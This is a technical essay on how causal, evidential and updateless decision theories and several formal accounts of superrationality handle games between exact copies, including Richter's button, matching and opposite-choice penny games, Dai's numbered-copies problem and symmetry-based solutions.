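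We can do the same for Richter's button. Let *x* be the probability that a causal theorist gives to her own pushing. Since she believes she is facing a copy, she gives the same probability to the copy's pushing. Her two options are then worth:

Pushing: 10*x* + 100(1 − *x*) = 100 − 90*x*

Not pushing: 100*x* − 1000(1 − *x*) = 1100*x* − 1000

The two options are equal when *x* is 110/119, or about 0.924, where each is worth about 16.8 euros, the figure Harper gives. Below that value of *x*, pushing looks better and she leans further towards it, while above it not pushing looks better and she leans back.

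The same probability is also the best common mixed strategy for two copies with private coins. If both push with probability *x*, each can expect:

*W*(*x*) = 10*x*² + 200*x*(1 − *x*) − 1000(1 − *x*)² = −1190*x*² + 2200*x* − 1000

The slope of this is 2200 − 2380*x*, which is twice the amount by which pushing looks better than not pushing. The same relation holds in every symmetric two-option game where both players always get the same payoff. In such a game, a causal theorist who moves towards whichever option looks better also raises the expected payoff for herself and her copy, even though she never considers what would happen if both of them changed.

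Harper calls an act ratifiable if no alternative looks better on the assumption that you have chosen that act. In Richter's game, neither pushing nor holding back is ratifiable, but pushing with probability 110/119 is. Harper considers this "exactly the right thing to do". With private coins, an evidential theorist would also choose this strategy, since it is worth more than the 10 euros from pushing for certain.

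However, Schwarz's duplicates live in a deterministic universe and don't have private coins. If whatever decides one's choice also decides the other's, they will both push with probability 110/119 and both hold back with probability 9/119. Each then expects to lose about 66 euros, when they could have had 10 by pushing for certain. Harper's solution depends on his assumption that a partner will match your probabilities but not the way your coin lands. If there is a chance *c* that the coins always land alike, and they are otherwise independent, pushing for certain is the best common strategy once *c* reaches 18/119, or about 15 per cent.

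Even with private coins, the causal theorist has no reason to stick to the mixture once she reaches the balancing point, because both options then look equally good to her. She could just as well not push. Gibbard calls such a strategy "weakly self-ratifying", because once adopted it looks as good as the alternatives but no better. He suggests that players in an ordinary game may not need to randomize, so long as each is suitably unsure what the other will do. But without private coins, this doesn't help someone who faces a copy, because once she knows her own decision, she knows the copy's too.

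Richter joined the discussion under Schwarz's post. He imagined that you and your copy made a living from this game and had already pushed together a thousand times. When you felt the urge to push, you could be confident that your copy felt it too. Richter thought that someone who pushes knowing that both will push has given up causal decision theory. Schwarz agreed that there was a conflict but concluded instead that a causal theorist can't be both confident about what she will do and reflective about it. He didn't find this so bad, since anyone certain that she would be better off not pushing should feel some inclination not to push. He was more troubled by the indifference at the balancing point.

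Causal theorists have continued to defend solutions like Harper's. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that proposals by Arntzenius and Wallace, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, often depend on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility. He tentatively prefers Joyce's alternative.

### Deliberating about pennies

In the matching game, suppose a causal theorist expects that she and her copy will each play heads with probability *x*. She then values heads at *x* and tails at 1 − *x*. If *x* is 0.6, she values heads at 0.6 and tails at 0.4, so she becomes more inclined to play heads. This raises the value of heads further, and the process continues until she is certain to play it. Her copy goes through the same steps and also plays heads. She gets stuck only if *x* starts at exactly one half, and even a trivial preference, such as one for alphabetical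 order, is enough to move her from there.

In the opposite-choice game, the values are reversed. The same slight leaning towards heads now gives tails a value of 0.6 and heads 0.4, so she moves back towards tails and settles at a probability of one half. With private coins, she expects half a point. If the coins always land alike, she and her copy get 0 however they decide, even though she thinks until the end that heads and tails each have an even chance of winning.

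*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015) uses the term "Decision Dependence" for the claim that what you ought to do, given your beliefs, sometimes depends on what you believe you will do. Causal theory makes what you ought to do depend on this belief in both penny games. Evidential theory doesn't in Richter's game without coins, where pushing is worth 10 and not pushing is worth −1000 whatever you expect to do.

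A causal theorist who thinks she is facing a copy will treat the matching game and the opposite-choice game differently, just as a superrational player does. She does so because she believes that the copy's inclinations follow her own. If she thought she was facing a stranger, she would treat the two games alike. Suppose she believes that Column will play heads with probability 0.6 whatever she is inclined to do. She then plays heads in the matching game and tails in the opposite-choice game, and her expected payoff is 0.6 in both.

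This belief also pairs the copy's options with her own, since she takes the copy to be as inclined towards heads as she is. If she thought the copy was as inclined towards tails as she was towards heads, a leaning would reinforce itself in the opposite-choice game and undermine itself in the matching game. So the trouble with renaming affects not only superrational reasoners but anyone who uses their own leanings to predict a copy's and has to decide which of the copy's options corresponds to which of their own.

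This table shows where such deliberation ends for copies with private coins, assuming that in the matching game they don't start exactly at one half:

| | Where causal deliberation ends | Expected payoff there | Best common strategy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching game** | Certain heads or certain tails | 1 | 1 |
| **Opposite-choice game** | Heads with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Richter's button** | Push with probability 110/119 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
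| **Schwarz's game** | Option 2 with probability 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Certain defection | 1 | 3 |

Even when both players always get the same payoff, deliberation doesn't always lead to the best common strategy. In Fourny's restaurant game, both players get 2 if they both order pizza, 1 if they both order sushi, and 0 if their orders differ. Suppose a causal theorist expects herself and her copy to order pizza with probability *x*. Pizza is then worth 2*x* to her and sushi 1 − *x*, so if *x* starts below one third, deliberation will lead her to choose sushi. Any small change from there would make things worse, so she stays, although she and her copy would both prefer pizza. An evidential theorist orders pizza straight away.

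### What a causal theorist can still deny

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting looks better by 1 + *x*, where *x* is the probability that the copy cooperates. So the more a causal theorist leans towards cooperating, the more she stands to gain by defecting. Wherever her leanings start, she ends up certain to defect. When copies deliberate this way, the payoff each can expect falls at every step, from 3 to 1. They don't notice this in their calculations, because each player's switch to defecting benefits her and harms the other. Believing that the other player is a copy changes how a causal theorist plays the game with pennies, but it gives her no reason to cooperate here.

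A causal decision theorist can also deny that a copy who loses the opposite-choice game has reasoned badly, since no theory could have helped. Richter's button is harder for her. She can deny that pushing for certain is rational, and if she has a private coin, she can point to a mixture that is worth more. Without one, none of her options is ratifiable. Harper regards such cases as "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal theory to recommend nothing. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) defends the maxim that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. On a simple reading, exact copies can't follow this maxim in Richter's game, because whoever pushes will think she could have had 100 euros by holding back, and whoever holds back will wish she had pushed. But two copies could never have collected the extra 90 euros that they regret missing when they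 push, whereas they could have avoided the loss of 1000 euros that they regret when they hold back.

Richter himself drew a more radical conclusion. In his dissertation, *Rational Choice and Expected Utility* (1985), he argued that in a clear sense rationality needn't require an agent to choose the option she can determine to have the highest payoff. A causal theorist is unlikely to accept this, since the point of her theory is to choose whatever would turn out better. But she may be able to keep her theory and still cooperate with her copy. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, argues that causal theorists should leave the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem, using a model that also represents how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her to act. If he is right, and Lewis is right that the two problems are the same, a causal theorist should also cooperate with her replica.

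## Copies that are told different numbers

With private coins, two copies win the opposite-choice game half the time. They could win every time if each saw something that distinguished it from the other. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, devised a problem where they do. Omega, an all-knowing being who often appears in such puzzles, tells you that there are now two copies of you, numbered 1 and 2, and your number is 1. You must choose A or B. If the two copies choose different options without talking to each other, each gets $10. Otherwise, both get nothing.

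This is the opposite-choice game with numbers added. People can easily solve it, for instance by having copy 1 choose A and copy 2 choose B, and some of Dai's readers said so. But Dai wanted to know whether an agent could find such a solution just by considering how the copies' choices are correlated.

### Choosing an act for each number

An updateless agent judges its options by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that such an agent should act as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $10. On heads, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now only loses you $10, but an updateless agent pays because, before the toss, being someone who would pay had an expected value of (100 − 10)/2 = $45.

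Dai's first version of the theory, UDT1, chooses an output for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of giving output *Y* to input *X* like this:

EU*ₓ*(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) *U*(*E*), summed over every possible history *E*

*U* measures how much the agent values a history. *M*, which Dai called the agent's mathematical intuition, is the probability of that history if the agent responds to *X* with *Y*. Dai left open how an agent would work out *M*.

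To use this formula, copy 1 needs to know what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses A. Dai considered both possibilities:

- If copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry it would choose B if copy 1 chose B. Both options are worth nothing.
- If copy 2 would choose B, then by symmetry it would choose A if copy 1 chose B. Both options seem to be worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

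The copies' options can be paired in two ways. If the agent pairs them by name, it correctly predicts that it will lose, but if it pairs them the other way, it wrongly expects to win. It doesn't use the numbers the copies were told in either case.

### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's revision, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares policies, which say what to do for each input. If *f* is a policy, its expected utility is:

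EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

The agent finds the best policy and only then looks up what it prescribes for the number it has seen. As McAllister notes, this calculation doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the best policy never needs to repeat it. With two numbers and two options, there are four policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
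| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good, so the copies still have to settle on one of them. If copy 1 follows "A if 1, B if 2" while copy 2 follows "B if 1, A if 2", both choose A and get nothing. Their choice between the winning policies is therefore a matching game:

| | Copy 2 follows "A if 1, B if 2" | Copy 2 follows "B if 1, A if 2" |
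|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 follows "A if 1, B if 2"** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Copy 1 follows "B if 1, A if 2"** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Copies are good at matching games. Both can take the policy that comes first in the list, or use any other tie-break they share.

When the copies have numbers, renaming also no longer changes the best result in the penny games. In the matching game, "always heads" wins. Swapping the names of copy 2's options turns this into the opposite-choice game, where the same two acts make up the policy "heads if 1, tails if 2", which also wins. The best policy is worth 1 in both games. Names still matter for the tie-break, because the copies must agree on which number and which option come first.

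Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma would also be much easier if its twenty players were given different numbers. They could adopt the policy that only player 1 sends a telegram, which would guarantee a winner. Before seeing their numbers, each player could expect $50 million on average instead of about $19 million. Player 7 would get nothing under this policy but would have no reason to break it, because nobody wins if two players send telegrams.

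The drawback is that there can be a huge number of policies to compare. With twenty numbers and two options, there are already about a million. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two acts and sees a red or green light after each one. It has 1,023 possible situations to plan for, and more than 10³⁰⁷ policies.

Dai later sketched a third version, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In this version, an agent chooses a program to turn itself into and how long to think first. Both copies would turn into the program "return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B", provided that one copy's choice of this program is positively correlated with the other's. This correlation makes them win, although a positive correlation between their acts would make them lose. Dai thought it reasonable to assume that the choices of program are correlated, though he wasn't very happy with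 the theory as a whole.

### Did the theory need revising?

One commenter argued that UDT1 could already solve the problem if the agent had suitable expectations. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so both expectations are correct.

Vladimir Nesov called this cheating because the commenter had worked out the answer first and then given the agent the expectations that led to it. The same method could make an agent choose the worst option in any problem.

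The commenter replied with three conditions that don't presuppose an answer. Each copy must be certain of what would follow from each option. It must get the payoff it expects from the choice it actually makes. And it must be right about what would have happened if only its own choice had been different. Only two sets of expectations meet all three conditions, and the copies win with either. The commenter still needed a tie-break to choose between them, and UDT1.1 needs one too.

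These conditions amount to a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, since each copy makes its best reply to what the other does. That is enough here because both such equilibria pay $10, but in other games a poor equilibrium would meet the same conditions. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. If the agent thinks the simulation has less than a one in three chance of choosing $20, whatever the agent does, then $10 looks better. A UDT1 agent can therefore choose $10, depending on its prior beliefs, whereas a UDT1.1 agent always chooses $20.

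Nesov also questioned Dai's assumption of symmetry. The inputs "1" and "2" are different, so the agent's estimates for them might differ slightly, perhaps by enough for the copies to choose different options. Dai answered that this would require something in the algorithm to treat the two inputs differently, and he saw nothing in UDT1 that did. A tie-break such as "take the first option if your number is odd" would work, but whoever added it would already have chosen a policy.

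A commenter on a later post, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, thought that assuming some kind of tie-break was basically what UDT1.1 did. The author disagreed, and imagined a version of Dai's problem where both copies prefer one of the winning outcomes: "A if 1, B if 2" pays them $11 each and "B if 1, A if 2" pays $10 each. There is no longer a tie, but UDT1 is still stuck if it relies on proofs. It looks for a provable statement of the form "if every copy who sees 1 chooses A, the payoff will be X", and there isn't one, because the payoff also depends on the copy who sees 2. UDT1.1 looks for statements about whole policies, which it can prove.

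The author's other example has only one equilibrium. An experimenter puts Alice and Bob in separate rooms and tells each of them which of two buttons to press. The two instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. UDT1 again can't prove what obeying would pay, because the other player may have received a different instruction.

The commenter objected that obeying is better unless you think it makes the other player less likely to obey. Even then it can't be worse, because Alice gets at least $100 if she obeys and at most $100 if she doesn't, whatever she believes about Bob. So an agent who uses probabilities can solve this game without the revision, and the example works only against the version of UDT1 that has to prove exact payoffs. The $11 problem is a better example, because an agent who uses probabilities could still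 be wrong about what its copy will do.

### Numbers in the prisoner's dilemma

Dai's copies always get the same payoff, so they have no conflict over which policy to follow. The prisoner's dilemma is different. The price of numbers, as Bunthut noted, is that copies no longer have to act alike there. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the four policies give:

| Policy | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets | Average |
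|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C if 1, D if 2 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D if 1, C if 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

A player who chooses a policy before learning their number, and is equally likely to be either copy, should always cooperate. But once copy 1 knows its number, it would prefer "D if 1, C if 2", which gives it 5. Copy 2 would prefer "C if 1, D if 2" for the same reason. If each copy follows the policy it prefers, both defect and get 1.

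The commenter's three conditions also lead to defection here. If both copies have the same input, changing the output for that input changes what both do, so they compare a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1. If their inputs are "1" and "2", changing the output for "1" doesn't change copy 2's choice, so defecting looks better whatever copy 2 does.

The copies still cooperate if they judge policies as though they hadn't read their numbers, or if they don't use the numbers in their reasoning. But a player can't deduce that both will cooperate just from having been copied. They also need to know what the other copy does with its number.

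Copies in a prisoner's dilemma sometimes do better by acting differently from each other. If a lone defector gets $8 instead of $5, a policy that tells one copy to cooperate and the other to defect earns an average of $4 per copy, compared with $3.25 at most if they randomize independently. But the copy told to cooperate gets nothing, so the policy works only if that copy follows it despite now having reason to regret it.

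Dai described a harder case, where two agents are identical except for their preferences and can't randomize:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Each would like to play D while the other plays C, but if both play D, they get nothing. Dai saw no principled way to choose between the two good outcomes. He suspected that if reasoning about correlations can't always coordinate copies who want the same thing, it can't be relied on to find fair outcomes for agents who want different things. We might instead have to specify a fair way of combining their preferences.

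Nesov thought it was clear how an agent could control both of its later copies by choosing a policy before they received their numbers, but far from clear how one copy could control the other afterwards. Two strangers can face the same coordination problem, but they have no common past self to choose a policy for them.

### Traffic lights

A policy that favours copy 1 does so every time, but a random signal can share the advantage between the copies. In a comment on *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, Demski gave this as one reason why correlated equilibria are usually a better way to think about games than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device picks an outcome and gives each player a signal about their own part in it, and no player can gain by ignoring their signal while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case where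 the players' signals are independent.

Demski's example was a traffic light in chicken. Half the time, Row sees green and Column sees red, and the other half the colors are swapped. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver who sees green gets 1 by going straight and 0 by yielding. A driver who sees red gets −1 by yielding and −10 by going straight. So both obey the light, and each expects 0 on average.

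In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10 and expects −0.1, slightly less than the average of 0 with the light. Two superrational drivers who always yield also get 0, but either could get 1 by going straight while the other yields. With the light, neither driver has a reason to disobey.

The light can help copies because it shows each one a different colour. Watching the same coin wouldn't help two copies in the opposite-choice game unless each also knew whether it was Row or Column.

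Demski suggested that without traffic lights, people might use other signals from their surroundings, which could explain practices such as reading entrails. Bunthut was suspicious of this, because the signals in a correlated equilibrium already have a meaning, such as green for "go", before anyone works out what to do. If the light showed blue to one driver and yellow to the other, and neither colour had a conventional meaning, the drivers would have to choose between "go on blue" and "go on yellow". This is another matching game, so the objection is serious for strangers but minor for copies.

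Bunthut also recalled a result that correlated equilibria are easier to learn than Nash equilibria, which seemed odd if the signals are added to the game. Demski explained that the signal in these results is the history of play, which even very simple learners can use. Signals can therefore acquire meaning through repetition.

Exact copies without private coins always have matching histories, so past play can't help them choose differently. Private coins let their histories diverge, which makes past play useful. If two copies play the opposite-choice game repeatedly and see each result, each can toss a fair coin every round until their choices differ, then keep repeating the choice that won. They lose one round on average before their first win, and none after it.

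### Messages between identical processes

Adam Shimi and Bunthut disagreed about whether copies could also break the symmetry by sending messages. Bunthut argued that a message from an exact copy is useless, because you can work out what it would say by asking yourself what you would have sent. If everything is deterministic and the copies' surroundings are identical, this is true however many messages they exchange. They start alike, so they send and receive the same first message and are still alike when they write the second.

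Shimi was thinking of processes with private coins. Each process tosses its coin *n* times, writes the results as an *n*-digit binary number, and sends the number to the other. The process with the smaller number then outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. The comparison fails only if the numbers are equal, which has probability 2^(−*n*), or about one in a thousand with ten tosses each and one in a million with twenty. In that case, Shimi has each process toss once more and output the result, which halves the chance of losing.

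The random numbers play the same role as the numbers in Dai's problem, and the processes again need to share a policy. "The process with the smaller number outputs 1" would work equally well, as long as both processes followed it.

In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that no deterministic procedure can elect a leader in a ring of identical processors that have no identifying numbers. Suppose all the processors start in the same state and work in step. Each sends its neighbours the same messages as every other processor does, and so receives the same messages too. They therefore remain in the same state as each other at every step, so if one declares itself leader, they all do.

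The proof depends on the shape of the network. Shimi mentioned three processes in a line, where the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each. The middle process can become leader without flipping any coins, although the two at the ends still can't tell themselves apart.

Processors in a ring can get around Angluin's result by tossing private coins and trying again whenever they fail. They could use Hofstadter's solution to the Platonia dilemma, with each of *N* processors volunteering with probability 1/*N*. If they know *N*, they can count the volunteers by passing messages round the ring, and repeat until there is exactly one. No fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough, but the chance of never succeeding is zero. Twenty processors need about 2.65 rounds on average, and the average stays below *e* (about 2.72) for any size of ring.

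## The matching game in four formal versions of superrationality

Hofstadter left superrationality as an idea with a few examples, and others have since tried to turn it into a theory that takes a game and returns a solution. The penny games are a hard test for such a theory because copies do well in one and badly in the other, although the two payoff tables differ only in the names of one player's options.

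### Players who expect to meet their own type

*Superrational types*, by Fernando Tohmé and Ignacio Viglizzo, calls an option "superrationally justifiable" if every player gets at least as much when all choose it as when all choose any other option. A Hofstadter equilibrium has the same condition but also requires the game to be symmetric. Heads and tails both meet the condition in the matching game, because the payoff is 1 whether both players choose heads or both choose tails. They also both meet it in the opposite-choice game, where the payoff is 0 in either case.

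The definition pairs options by name, even when the payoffs suggest a better pairing. Here is one of the paper's examples:

| | Column chooses *a* | Column chooses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses *a*** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses *b*** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Only *b* is justifiable, so each player gets 1, although both would get 2 if Column chose *a*. If we swap the names of Column's options, *b* is still the only justifiable option, but each player gets 2. Tohmé and Viglizzo avoid cases like this by concentrating on symmetric games, but that doesn't help with the opposite-choice game, which is symmetric.

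To explain why anyone would choose a justifiable option, they use types. A type is a full description of what a player believes about the other players' choices and types. A player with a superrational type is certain that the others all have her type and that they will all choose a particular justifiable option. The matching game has two such types. A heads type is certain that she is facing another heads type, who will play heads, and a tails type is certain of the same thing about tails.

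These beliefs don't determine what the player herself will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate could still get 5 by defecting. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a rule that a player with a superrational type chooses the option she expects everyone else to choose. They prove that if a game has exactly one justifiable option, players who have superrational types and follow the rule will all choose it. These conditions are demanding, but Tohmé and Viglizzo point out that the conditions for Nash equilibrium are too, since each player must know what the others will do.

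The proof fails if two options are justifiable. In the matching game, Row may be a heads type and Column a tails type. Each follows the rule, certain that the other shares her type, and both get 0. In the opposite-choice game, the same two players each expect 0 and get 1, because each is wrong about the other's type.

Exact copies can't be wrong in this way. If both are heads types or both are tails types, they win the matching game and lose the opposite-choice game. To describe how copies win in these terms, we have to add that the players actually have the same type, because the theorem requires only that each player is certain they do.

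The paper extends the definitions and the theorem to mixed strategies. In the opposite-choice game, tossing a fair coin is the only justifiable mixed strategy, so the theorem guarantees that players will converge on it, and each expects to win half the time. Oddly, the theorem doesn't apply to the matching game, which copies can always win, because playing heads for certain and playing tails for certain are both justifiable.

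Towards the end of the paper, Tohmé and Viglizzo allow the players to have different lists of types. They match one of Row's types with one of Column's if each expects the same choices from players of corresponding types. "The same choices" still means choices with the same name, and they leave games with more general symmetries to later work.

### Ruling out outcomes one at a time

A second theory makes no use of a diagonal and doesn't require the players to have the same options. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, imagines players who all know the outcome of the game in advance, and who would also have known it if it had been different. They are rational, and would still have been rational if they had chosen differently. An outcome that is consistent with all this is a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, and we can look for one by elimination:

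1. For each of a player's options, find the lowest payoff it could lead to. The highest of these is the payoff that the player can guarantee.
2. Rule out every outcome that gives any player less than they can guarantee.
3. Repeat these steps with the outcomes that are left, ignoring any option that has none, until a round rules out nothing more.

Outcomes that survive the first round are "individually rational". A player who knew that an eliminated outcome was coming would have done better to choose the option that guaranteed them more, so a rational player wouldn't have helped to bring that outcome about. In later rounds, the players also know that the eliminated outcomes are impossible, so they may be able to guarantee themselves more.

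In Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma, a player gets at least 0 from C and at least 1 from D, so each player can guarantee 1. This rules out the two outcomes where only one player defects, because the cooperator gets 0. In the two outcomes that remain, both players make the same choice, so C guarantees 3. This rules out mutual defection, which gives each player 1, and leaves only mutual cooperation.

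We never compare Row's C with Column's C in these steps, so if we swap the marks on one player's buttons, we rule out the same acts in the same order, and both players still cooperate.

Fourny sees this as a different kind of argument from the one in *Superrational types*, which he reads as an evidential account based on what players believe about one another. Like a causal theorist, he considers what would have happened if you had chosen differently, but he doesn't assume that the other player's choice would have stayed the same.

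He proves that if no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, at most one outcome survives, and any surviving outcome is Pareto-optimal. In one of his asymmetric examples, the surviving outcome gives the players payoffs of 6 and 8, while the game's Nash equilibrium gives them 5 and 6.

Sometimes the elimination leaves no outcome. In the version of chicken used earlier, each driver can guarantee −1 by yielding, which rules out the crash. Once a crash is impossible, a driver who goes straight is sure to get 1. No outcome gives both drivers 1, so the second round rules out every remaining outcome, including the Hofstadter equilibrium, in which both yield. Out of 12 million games with two players and three options each, about 9 million had a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

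### Adding noise to the penny games

The penny games violate the assumption about indifference, because each player is indifferent between the two winning outcomes and between the two losing ones. If we try the elimination anyway, it removes no outcomes in either game. Heads and tails could each lead to 0, so a player can guarantee only 0, and all four outcomes give each player at least that much.

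Fourny says he is unsure what Hofstadter would think of ties, since having several solutions contradicts the premise that reason leads everyone to one answer. For practical purposes, he suggests removing ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs.

In the penny games, the result depends on the noise. If the noise makes two heads slightly better than two tails for both players of the matching game, two heads is the best outcome for each, so no round can eliminate it, and it becomes the equilibrium. If Row slightly prefers two heads and Column slightly prefers two tails, there is no equilibrium, because once the losing outcomes are eliminated, each player can guarantee their own favourite payoff, and neither winning outcome gives both players theirs.

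If the players are copies, the noise has to keep their situations identical. In the matching game, two heads must then pay both players the same amount, and so must two tails. The players therefore prefer the same winning outcome, and there is always an equilibrium. The opposite-choice game with this kind of noise might look like this:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | 0.01, 0.01 | 1.01, 1 |
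| **Row plays tails** | 1, 1.01 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets slightly more for being the one who plays heads. At first, each can guarantee 0.01 by playing heads, which rules out both playing tails. Each can then guarantee 1 by playing tails, which rules out both playing heads. Only the two winning outcomes remain, so each can now guarantee 1.01 by playing heads. But each of these outcomes gives one player only 1, so the next round rules out both outcomes.

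Other noise of this kind leads to the same result. Fourny proves that in a symmetric game without ties, any equilibrium must lie on the diagonal, because swapping the players would turn an off-diagonal equilibrium into a second equilibrium. In the opposite-choice game, both diagonal outcomes are worse for both players than either off-diagonal outcome, so neither diagonal outcome is Pareto-optimal.

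With symmetric noise, the theory therefore distinguishes the penny games much as a superrational player does: only the matching game has an equilibrium worth about 1. But this difference comes from our choice of noise. We required the noise to keep the copies' situations identical, which meant comparing Row's heads with Column's heads. The elimination never makes that comparison. If the noise instead always gave both players equal payoffs, each game would have an equilibrium in which both players win.

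### Merging the players into one

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about superrationality in *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015) and later sketched a different proposal in a forum post. The later proposal covers only finite games without randomization.

A symmetry, in her sense, rearranges the players and their options in a way that preserves how each player ranks the outcomes. Her definition is looser than the one used for the player-swapping symmetries discussed earlier, which had to preserve the exact payoffs. A symmetry is "flat" if it never renames the options of a player it leaves in place. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, swapping the players and keeping the option names is a flat symmetry, because no player stays in place.

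Kosoy uses flat symmetries to turn a game into a smaller one, called a quotient game. Players whom the symmetries exchange become a single player, who chooses for all of them. This merged player can choose only combinations that the symmetries leave unchanged, and gets the average of the original players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the merged player can choose C for both players, for a payoff of 3, or D for both, for a payoff of 1, so the solution is to cooperate. This is the superrational argument, with the step "we will choose the same" built into the merged player's options.

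Many games have no such symmetry as a whole but contain a smaller game that does. Suppose Row has a third option in the prisoner's dilemma, to leave, which gives both players 2 whatever Column does. Row now has more options than Column, so we can't exchange the players. But we can group Row's C and D as "stay". If Row stays, the rest of the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where merging the players gives each of them 3. Row therefore stays, because 3 is more than the 2 from leaving, but would leave if it expected both players to defect.

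Kosoy calls any outcome reached by steps like these a local symmetry presolution. Every game has at least one, because we can always split the game so that the players choose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. Splitting it this way uses no symmetry, so she prefers presolutions that use more. To compare them, she takes the set of outcomes compatible with the symmetries used to reach each presolution. A presolution is a local symmetry solution if no other presolution's set is a strict subset of its own.

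### The matching game has too many symmetries

The matching game allows two ways of exchanging the players, one that pairs heads with heads and one that pairs heads with tails. The first leaves two outcomes unchanged, one where both players choose heads and one where both choose tails. The merged player gets 1 from either outcome, so both outcomes are solutions.

The second exchange leaves the other two outcomes unchanged. If Row plays heads and Column plays tails, the exchange gives Row the option paired with Column's tails, which is heads, and Column the option paired with Row's heads, which is tails. The merged player can therefore choose only between the two losing outcomes. Both have a payoff of 0, so both are also solutions.

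Neither pair of outcomes contains the other, so the preference for smaller sets doesn't rule out either one. Every outcome of the matching game is therefore a local symmetry solution, as Kosoy notes.

We can also use both exchanges together. Carrying out one and then the other returns the players to where they started. But the first exchange sends Row's heads to Column's heads, and the second sends Column's heads to Row's tails, so together they leave both players in place and swap heads and tails for each of them. This isn't flat, and no pure strategy respects it, since a player who chose heads would also have to choose tails. The only strategy that stays the same is to toss a fair coin.

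The opposite-choice game has the same two exchanges and the same four solutions, but the exchange that pairs options by name now leads to the losing outcomes, and the other exchange leads to the winning ones.

The other games discussed so far have fewer symmetries, so they cause less trouble. In chicken, only the exchange by name preserves the drivers' rankings. It leaves a choice between both yielding and both going straight, and the merged driver yields. Kosoy's theory therefore has a solution here, but Fourny's has none. In the Battle of the Sexes, the only exchange that preserves the rankings pairs each player's favourite with the other's favourite. If going to your favourite alone is worth a little more than nothing, the solution is for each player to go to their own favourite, so they spend the evening apart.

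A small change to the matching game also removes the problem. Suppose each player gets 2 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails, and 0 if they choose differently, as in the restaurant game with pizza and sushi. An exchange that paired heads with tails would turn the best outcome into the second best, so the only exchange left is the one that pairs options by name. The merged player then chooses heads for both.

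This result needs explaining, even if it seems obvious, because two tails is also a Nash equilibrium. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that standard game theory can't explain why players choose the outcome that is best for everyone in such games. They defend an explanation in which people who identify with a group reason as a team and do their part in what is best for it. Kosoy's merged player has a role similar to the team's, but it comes from the game's symmetries and doesn't require anyone to identify with a group.

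Kosoy also considers adding a fair coin toss to the matching game as a third option, and thinks every solution would then give a payoff of at least one quarter. If we merge the players by only one of the two exchanges, the merged player gets more than that. It still gets 1 when heads is paired with heads, and it can get one half when heads is paired with tails by tossing coins for both players. Kosoy believes payoffs would approach the best possible if the players could randomize, the game lasted long enough, and the theory placed some constraints on the symmetries, but she leaves the details to future work.

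### Similar players and a shared coin

*Similarity as an extension of symmetry and its application to superrationality* (2021) extends superrationality in another way. It still allows options to be renamed, but no longer restricts the players to the diagonal of the payoff matrix, where both choose the same option. It defines two players as similar if a symmetry of the game swaps them, as in the Battle of the Sexes.

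The paper proposes that each Pareto-optimal outcome should be equally likely in games where all the players are similar. In the matching game, these outcomes are both players choosing heads and both choosing tails. In the opposite-choice game, they are the two outcomes where one player chooses heads and the other chooses tails. Each player gets 1 in both games, so renaming makes no difference.

This result requires the players to follow the same coin. The paper describes them as tossing a coin, but it assigns probabilities to whole outcomes, not to each player's choice. In the Battle of the Sexes, the proposal gives each player an expected payoff of 3/2, twice the most that copies can expect from separate coins. In the opposite-choice game, copies would need to know which of them is Row, in addition to sharing a coin.

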